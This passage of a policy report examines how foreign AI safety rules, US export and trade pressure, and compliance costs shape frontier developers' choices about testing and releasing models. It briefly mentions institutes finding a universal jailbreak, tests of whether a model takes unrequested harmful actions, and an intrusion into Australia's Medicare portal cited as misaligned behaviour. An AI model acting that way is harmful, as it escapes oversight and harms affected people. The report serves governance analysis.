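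Accounts of the arrangement differ sharply. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who insisted that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could have the new models. The official was probably right about the law, but a binding order had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect something worse if it refused.

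The administration's August review process covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, so it does not affect AISI's tests of open-weight models. When TechCentral.ie reported on the process, it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details or how it would enforce them. In September, Ruberry described growing concern about the lack of transparency. If the rules stay secret, a foreign government cannot plan its tests around the American ones, and a developer cannot easily prove that Washington caused a delay.

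### What CAISI's agreements do

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that a spokesperson said its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. Reuters journalists Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report that the testing is voluntary and that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the department's website.

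CAISI cannot use such an agreement to forbid a release. But another part of the Commerce Department administers export controls, so a developer that refused to work with CAISI would still face a department with binding powers. Renegotiated agreements might also include promises about what a company may show foreign testers, though the missing details make this difficult to check.

### How American cooperation has helped AISI

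The US government has also made British testing easier. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would develop tests together, carry out at least one joint exercise and consider exchanging staff. That August, when the US institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it said it would work closely with AISI to suggest ways to make the companies' models safer. The companies could therefore treat AISI as a partner of their own government when they gave it access to their models.

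In November 2024, the US and UK institutes, now called CAISI and AISI, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. Joint work lets a company answer one set of technical questions instead of two, and lets each institute check the other's results. It also led Anthropic to rebuild part of its safeguards in 2025, after the institutes found a universal jailbreak.

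In September 2025 the United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum promising to strengthen the partnership between CAISI and AISI, improve their understanding of advanced models and exchange staff. The United States signed similar memoranda with Japan and South Korea that October. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary told Japan that its government and companies would soon receive Mythos. A foreign government on good terms with Washington can thus get help that its own law could not require a developer to give.

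AISI has not depended entirely on CAISI. It has its own agreements with developers and published its own results on Mythos Preview and Astra. In August 2026 Narayan said that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model, according to the Reuters journalist Sandle, but within weeks AISI had missed out on early access to Mythos 5.1.

### Tariffs and foreign digital rules

The US government can use trade law to put pressure on other countries over rules they have already passed. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US trade representative investigate a foreign practice that unfairly burdens American business, and then impose tariffs or other restrictions. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them.

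Trump had prepared to use this power against digital rules a year earlier. In a February 2025 memorandum, he directed officials to consider new investigations of digital services taxes and to examine whether European and British rules pushed American companies to design products that restricted speech. That August he threatened additional tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies.

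Washington has written some of these demands into agreements with the countries in question:

- In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The text mentions network fees and online platforms, but not AI.
- Japan has accepted a more specific limit since January 2020, under its Digital Trade Agreement with the United States. Neither country may demand a company's source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software there. Regulators can still ask for code in a particular investigation.
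- Britain and the United States agreed in May 2025 to negotiate on digital trade. In December the United States paused the Technology Prosperity Deal, reportedly because it was dissatisfied with Britain's position on digital rules and food standards, among other things.

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to both Korean and foreign companies, but only foreign companies must appoint a domestic representative. American officials could call that duty discriminatory. They could say the same of the 10^26 FLOP threshold if only American companies trained models that large. South Korea could answer that the threshold depends on size, not nationality, and that a regulator needs some way to contact a company abroad.

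Japan's agreement with the US probably leaves room for a testing law, because a tester can send a model thousands of questions without seeing the code that runs it. The agreement's source code clause would be more of an obstacle if Japan wanted to inspect a developer's training software before allowing a launch. It is debatable whether a model's weights count as source code.

### Has trade pressure changed an AI rule?

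No government has clearly repealed or weakened an AI safety rule because of an American trade threat. Such threats can work on other digital policies. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it. A tax is a simple target, however, because the government can cancel it and both sides can see how much the companies save.

The evidence on AI is less clear. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, after American officials complained. Large European companies had also asked for a delay, so the effect of the American complaints is impossible to measure. The Commission still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

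Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain moved towards American priorities in 2025. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. These moves are decent evidence of a change in emphasis, but Britain had no binding AI safety rule to give up. The article also claims that AISI now deals only with security. This looks too strong, because AISI later tested whether Astra would take harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

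South Korea promised a grace period for fines under its Act, but Korean companies wanted one as well. The government kept the decree largely as drafted despite American industry's objections. Britain opened its consultation on extending the Online Safety Act to more chatbots in December 2026. US government pressure evidently did not prevent these measures. It may have discouraged stricter proposals that ministers never published, but outsiders could not see that effect.

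### Would a foreign law have secured Mythos 5.1?

AISI's access depends on the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the US government. Either can end it without breaking a law or giving a public explanation. In the only about six weeks between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models that AISI reportedly did not test first. The voluntary system also recovered quickly, since the reversal came 17 days after Politico's report and needed no court case or new treaty.

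If the White House had only asked Anthropic to hold the model back, a British testing law would have changed Anthropic's position. Anthropic could have told the administration that British law required a test, and the request would not have given it a legal excuse to refuse AISI. It would have had to weigh a fine and the risk to its British business against displeasing its own government. A company with valuable US government contracts might still have accepted the fine.

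The law's reach would have depended on its wording. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so a duty triggered by offering a particular product in Britain would not have covered it. But Fable 5.1, which anyone could use, is the same underlying model. A duty attached to that model, whatever its safeguards, would have applied as soon as Anthropic offered Fable to British users, and AISI could have demanded a version without those safeguards. Anthropic could have avoided this duty by keeping Fable out of Britain too, but at a much higher cost.

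South Korea's Act would have given its government only a report on the model's risks, and only if Mythos 5.1 met all the conditions for the safety duty. The White House request seems to have covered sharing models, not reports, so Anthropic could probably have sent the report without going against the request.

A binding US export order would probably prevail over any foreign statute. American courts can reach Anthropic's executives, computers and most of its staff, and the penalties for violating it include prison. Britain could fine Anthropic or shut it out of the British market, but neither step would get Britain the model. A British court might also hesitate to punish a company for not doing something that would be a crime in its own country. The EU could face the same conflict under the AI Act, despite its much larger fines.

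A testing law could also invite trade retaliation. The United States might describe compulsory access as a threat to American trade secrets or as a barrier aimed at American companies, since most of the models covered would be American. Britain could weaken these objections by applying the duty to every developer above the same capability threshold and by protecting what it received. AISI's security failure in July would make a promise of protection less convincing.

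Britain would have more secure access with both a domestic law and an agreement with the US government. The law would require the developer to provide the model. The agreement would exempt AISI's testers from export restrictions and limit how long AISI had to wait for US agencies to finish their own tests. It would also need to name its exceptions and require written notice before either side suspended access. A future administration could still withdraw, but AISI would know when it had lost access and who had made the decision.

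## When does a foreign rule change a model everywhere, and not just in one country?

If the US government does not intervene, an American developer can follow a foreign rule for all its users, follow it only in the country concerned, break it, or leave that market. The choice depends largely on cost.

### The Brussels effect and its conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU had spread its rules through much of world commerce without relying on treaties or other governments' help. Companies may apply EU rules to customers elsewhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Other governments may copy the rules into their own law, which is the de jure effect.

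Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The market is large. Few global companies can afford to give up their EU customers.
2. The government has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the skill and power to write rules and make companies follow them.
3. It chooses strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard can often sell the same product under laxer ones.
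4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Investors can take capital elsewhere, but consumers stay where they live.
5. Companies find it hard or expensive to split their products or conduct by country, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

The fifth condition does most to explain why a company follows one EU rule worldwide and confines another to Europe. Sometimes the obstacle to treating Europe separately is legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete one country at a time. Sometimes the company has no technical way to separate one market from the rest, or could do so only by giving up the savings from large-scale production. A company may also keep a single standard to protect its reputation, because customers elsewhere might resent having weaker safeguards than Europeans.

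Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia together account for about a tenth of world output, so none of them alone comes close to meeting the first condition. Britain has unusual regulatory capacity in AISI, but no law that lets AISI require a test. Japan has chosen not to penalise developers.

### Applying the theory to AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's account to the draft EU AI Act. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, and they separated two decisions. A company first decides whether the market is worth staying in. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. It will do so if

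R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

All these terms concern sales outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of its compliance cost that grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding amounts for a non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that separate version, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

The cost of making separate versions of a product for different markets depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. Tesla forked late when it responded to European driver-assistance rules with a software update that limited Autopilot only in Europe. A rule about training data could force an early fork, which would require a second training run and a second set of tests. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the EU's rules to affect some large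 general-purpose models worldwide, but were less confident about rules requiring chatbot notices, which a company can show only to users with European internet addresses.

Later writers have been more doubtful. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI brings fundamental uncertainty, whereas earlier EU successes dealt with familiar problems such as privacy. Crum expects governments to try different rules and borrow selectively from one another. He also questions whether a few giants will dominate the AI market as they do much of the internet. This doubt is weaker for frontier models, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them.

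The EU has since weakened its own example with the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. AI, Law, and Otter Things' *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), a newsletter by a legal scholar, points out that lawmakers elsewhere used to ask companies why they could follow detailed rules in Europe but not at home. Opponents can now reply that Europe tried strict rules and regretted it. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, concludes that the EU adopted the package under American pressure. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further digital reforms.

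These criticisms mostly concern whether other governments will copy the Act. They matter less to a developer that already sells in the EU and has only one set of weights to test.

### Which parts of an AI product can a developer split?

Security and risk assessment are the hardest duties to vary by country, because the same weights serve users everywhere. A developer could write a separate risk report for each government but would have little reason to repeat the experiments. For these duties, the developer faces only the first of Siegmann and Anderljung's two decisions, whether to stay in the market.

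A developer's response to a danger is easier to vary by country. Suppose a test for the South Korean government shows that a model gives useful help with pathogens. The developer could train the model to refuse everyone, add a classifier for everyone, or block biology questions only from South Korea. The last option might satisfy a law that protects Korean users. To fix the danger everywhere, the law would have to require safeguards on the model itself, and the government would have to justify regulating what the company offers people abroad.

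A rule about training could change a model everywhere or only in one country. Few companies would repeat the main training run for a middle-sized country, but a valuable enough market can justify a separate version, as Apple's model for China shows.

A developer can easily vary filters, labels, age checks and data storage by country, as well as the release date of a model that runs on its own servers. Keeping open weights out of one country is harder, because someone can download them elsewhere and send them across the border.

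### Models that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on splitting. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

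One of the delays affected Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest on an index of capabilities. Anthropic launched the web version in the EU 71 days after the American launch, but European software developers could use the model through the API from the first day. Anthropic therefore split the release by product as well as by country.

Other companies treated Britain and the EU differently. OpenAI brought ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to Britain in the autumn of 2024 but not to the EU (Euronews, 2024). But its video tool Sora, launched widely elsewhere in December 2024, was still missing from both markets the following month (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI Overviews, which answer search queries directly, came to Europe nine months after their American launch, and at first to only eight EU countries. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger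 and Instagram took 18 months to arrive.

GovAI's researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Data protection was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but their data end before the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

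The figure of 56 may be too high, because companies have a motive to blame regulation and the study relies on public sources, which often include the companies' own explanations. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being cautious.

Delay figures also miss changes that a company made everywhere. If Google altered a model worldwide to satisfy a European regulator and then launched it on the same day in every market, the study would record no delay. The study found no delays of public releases in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have become better at complying, or regulators may have made their demands clearer, but the figures do not measure whether any models became safer. They do establish that developers can and do keep a model from one region while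 selling it unchanged in others.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year, and 2% of that, or $400 million, comes from one middle-sized country. If it keeps half of that $400 million after paying to run the models, leaving the country would cost it $200 million a year. These figures are assumptions, though the margin of one half is at the low end of an estimate by venture capitalists that Siegmann and Anderljung cite.

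The cost of complying is even harder to estimate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* examines a proposed American rule on reporting about advanced models. The government expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low, and one executive guessed that a company would pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. The article warns that such estimates are notoriously unreliable. For comparison, 68% of American companies in a 2017 survey expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the EU's data protection law.

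Testing a model and monitoring incidents cost more than filling in forms, so we assume that the country's safety duty adds $10 million a year to what the developer would spend anyway. The developer could avoid the duty by selling only an older, exempt model there, but it would then lose $40 million in profit. The table compares its options under this duty and two others.

| Duty and penalty | Comply globally | Comply locally | Refuse | Leave | Cheapest choice |
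|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model; fine of $21,000 | $10m | $40m | $0.02m | $200m | Pay the fine |
| Test the model; 25% chance of having to pay $100m | $10m | $40m | $25m | $200m | Comply globally |
| Label every answer; 25% chance of having to pay $100m | $5m | $1m | $25m | $200m | Comply locally |
| Retrain the model to a costly new design; near-certain fine of $500m | $300m | $400m | $500m | $200m | Leave |

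The first fine is the size of South Korea's maximum and is far too small to affect the choice. If the chance of having to pay is 25%, compliance is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $40 million.

Market size matters less than Bradford's first condition suggests when compliance is cheap. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales and a 50% profit margin would rather spend $10 million on compliance than leave a country where it sells more than $20 million a year. A small country can therefore require a test or a report without driving the developer away, but only a large one can require an expensive redesign.

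The same figures help explain why developers so often delay only the local launch. If a government requires a wait, and each month of delay loses the same share of sales in every market, delaying only the local launch costs one-fiftieth as much as delaying the launch everywhere. Launching everywhere on the same date would have to be very valuable to make up the difference.

The example leaves out the fear of setting a precedent. A developer might refuse a duty that costs $10 million if it expected 30 other countries to follow with slightly different versions. But it might accept an unprofitable duty in a country where it employs important researchers.

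### What a foreign duty adds to American ones

The burden of a foreign duty also depends on what American law already requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under all nine, a developer should assess risks, reduce them, write a safety framework and publish it, at least in edited form. CSIS observes that the state bills closest to companies' existing practice became law, while the strictest ones failed.

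SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act applies from 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Kim reports that New York had begun registering the companies covered by the act by mid-November 2026.

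The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It includes promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal teams that monitor model safety and to hire outside auditors, but they face no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

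A foreign government that asked for a safety framework and a report on serious incidents would therefore be asking for much of what California and New York already require. If American rules accounted for $9 million of the $10 million in the example, the foreign rule would cost the developer only $1 million more. The developer would probably comply without much resistance, and its models would hardly change.

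Foreign rules add more where American ones are narrow. California's SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report on it. Australia's planned duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover such a case much more clearly.

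Independent testing is another gap. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the bills became law. Illinois has since approved a law that requires such evaluation, and the companies that signed the accord have promised audits. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays may be less demanding than a foreign institute.

A foreign duty that changes nothing now could matter later, because American rules may not last and Congress cannot override foreign laws such as Australia's. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override state AI laws, including California's, and a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The companies could abandon the accord at any time, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it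 binding.

In the example, if American rules were repealed, the developer could save the full $10 million by ending its tests. A foreign fine with an expected cost of $25 million would still make it cheaper to keep testing, but a fine of $21,000 would not. The Omnibus shows that foreign governments can weaken their laws too, sometimes in response to the same American pressure.

### Do foreign rules strengthen safety staff?

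Some supporters of foreign rules expect them to work partly through people inside the companies. A safety researcher who wants two more weeks of testing has to persuade managers who are watching a competitor's launch. If a foreign law requires the testing, the researcher can point to a deadline and a penalty, and the company's lawyers have reason to support the researcher.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He did not say that a foreign rule had helped or would have helped.

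Privacy law offers a closer parallel. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies. The officers said that state data-breach laws and the threat of federal enforcement had helped them win attention and resources. Those rules were domestic. The officers also came from companies known for taking privacy seriously, so less committed companies may have responded differently.

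Neither example shows that a foreign AI rule got a safety team more time or money. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, because the companies described what they changed but not who argued for it. A documented jailbreak from AISI would help an engineer who wanted stronger safeguards, but the company might have fixed the problem anyway.

Employees can also make it riskier for a company to treat countries differently. Siegmann and Anderljung note that staff at large technology companies have campaigned against some of their employers' decisions, such as doing military work, and suggest that similar protests could damage a company that sold a less safe version of its model abroad. SB 53 adds some protection for employees who raise safety concerns, which may help them more directly than a foreign law would.

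A foreign rule could also weaken safety staff if it mainly requires paperwork. A company might hire more lawyers to write reports and give its testers no extra resources. Managers could then refuse requests for further tests on the grounds that the company has already met its legal duties. A rule is more likely to help the testers if it specifies the work, such as a minimum testing period, and if a regulator with technical knowledge asks about the results.

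### Could several countries act together?

Countries that share a standard make compliance cheaper. With mutual recognition, each government accepts a test that another has carried out or approved, so a developer can do one test and enter several markets. Refusing the test becomes more expensive only if the countries also agree that a developer that refuses it loses access to all of their markets.

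In the example, the developer would leave one country to avoid a $300 million redesign. If five such countries agreed to act together, leaving would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would redesign the model for everyone. But the agreement would work only if all five kept to it. If the developer could leave one country and keep selling in the other four, leaving would again cost only $200 million a year.

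The countries would be under strong pressure to drop the requirement. A developer could offer early access or a new office to the first government that did so, and Washington could threaten one member with tariffs. A common duty would be easier to defend if it were cheap to comply with, because no developer would gain much by fighting it.

Governments have already worked together on testing methods. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of AI safety institutes, whose members included Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The institutes have run joint tests that help them compare techniques and find out why their results differ. But joining the network did not oblige any government to accept another's results or to keep an untested model off its market.

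In product safety law, New Zealand accepts some products with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, without further checks of its own. South Korea could similarly recognize a risk report that a developer had written for the EU. Recognition would be hardest where the rules cover different models. A report written under the EU's threshold would include many models that South Korea's law does not cover, but it might leave out a danger that Korean officials wanted tested.

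Joint testing would also need to protect secrets. A developer that gave five governments a version of its model without guardrails would have to trust the security of all five. The risk would be lower if one institute tested the model and shared only the results. Britain's AISI is the obvious candidate because of its experience, despite its testing accident in July 2026.

*Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, from the European think tank ECDPM, calls for the EU to develop common digital standards with partners such as India, Brazil and Japan. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report that participants in a policy dialogue broadly agreed that AI needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. Private evaluators could serve several countries, but governments would have to agree on who may accredit them and who pays.

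The EU would be the most valuable partner for a group of middle-sized countries because it already has a large market, binding duties and fines large enough to matter to developers. Britain could offer skilled testers, and countries such as Australia and South Korea could recognise the test results in their own laws. Such an agreement would require less of each government than a new treaty, and developers would have a practical reason to accept it if one test replaced several.
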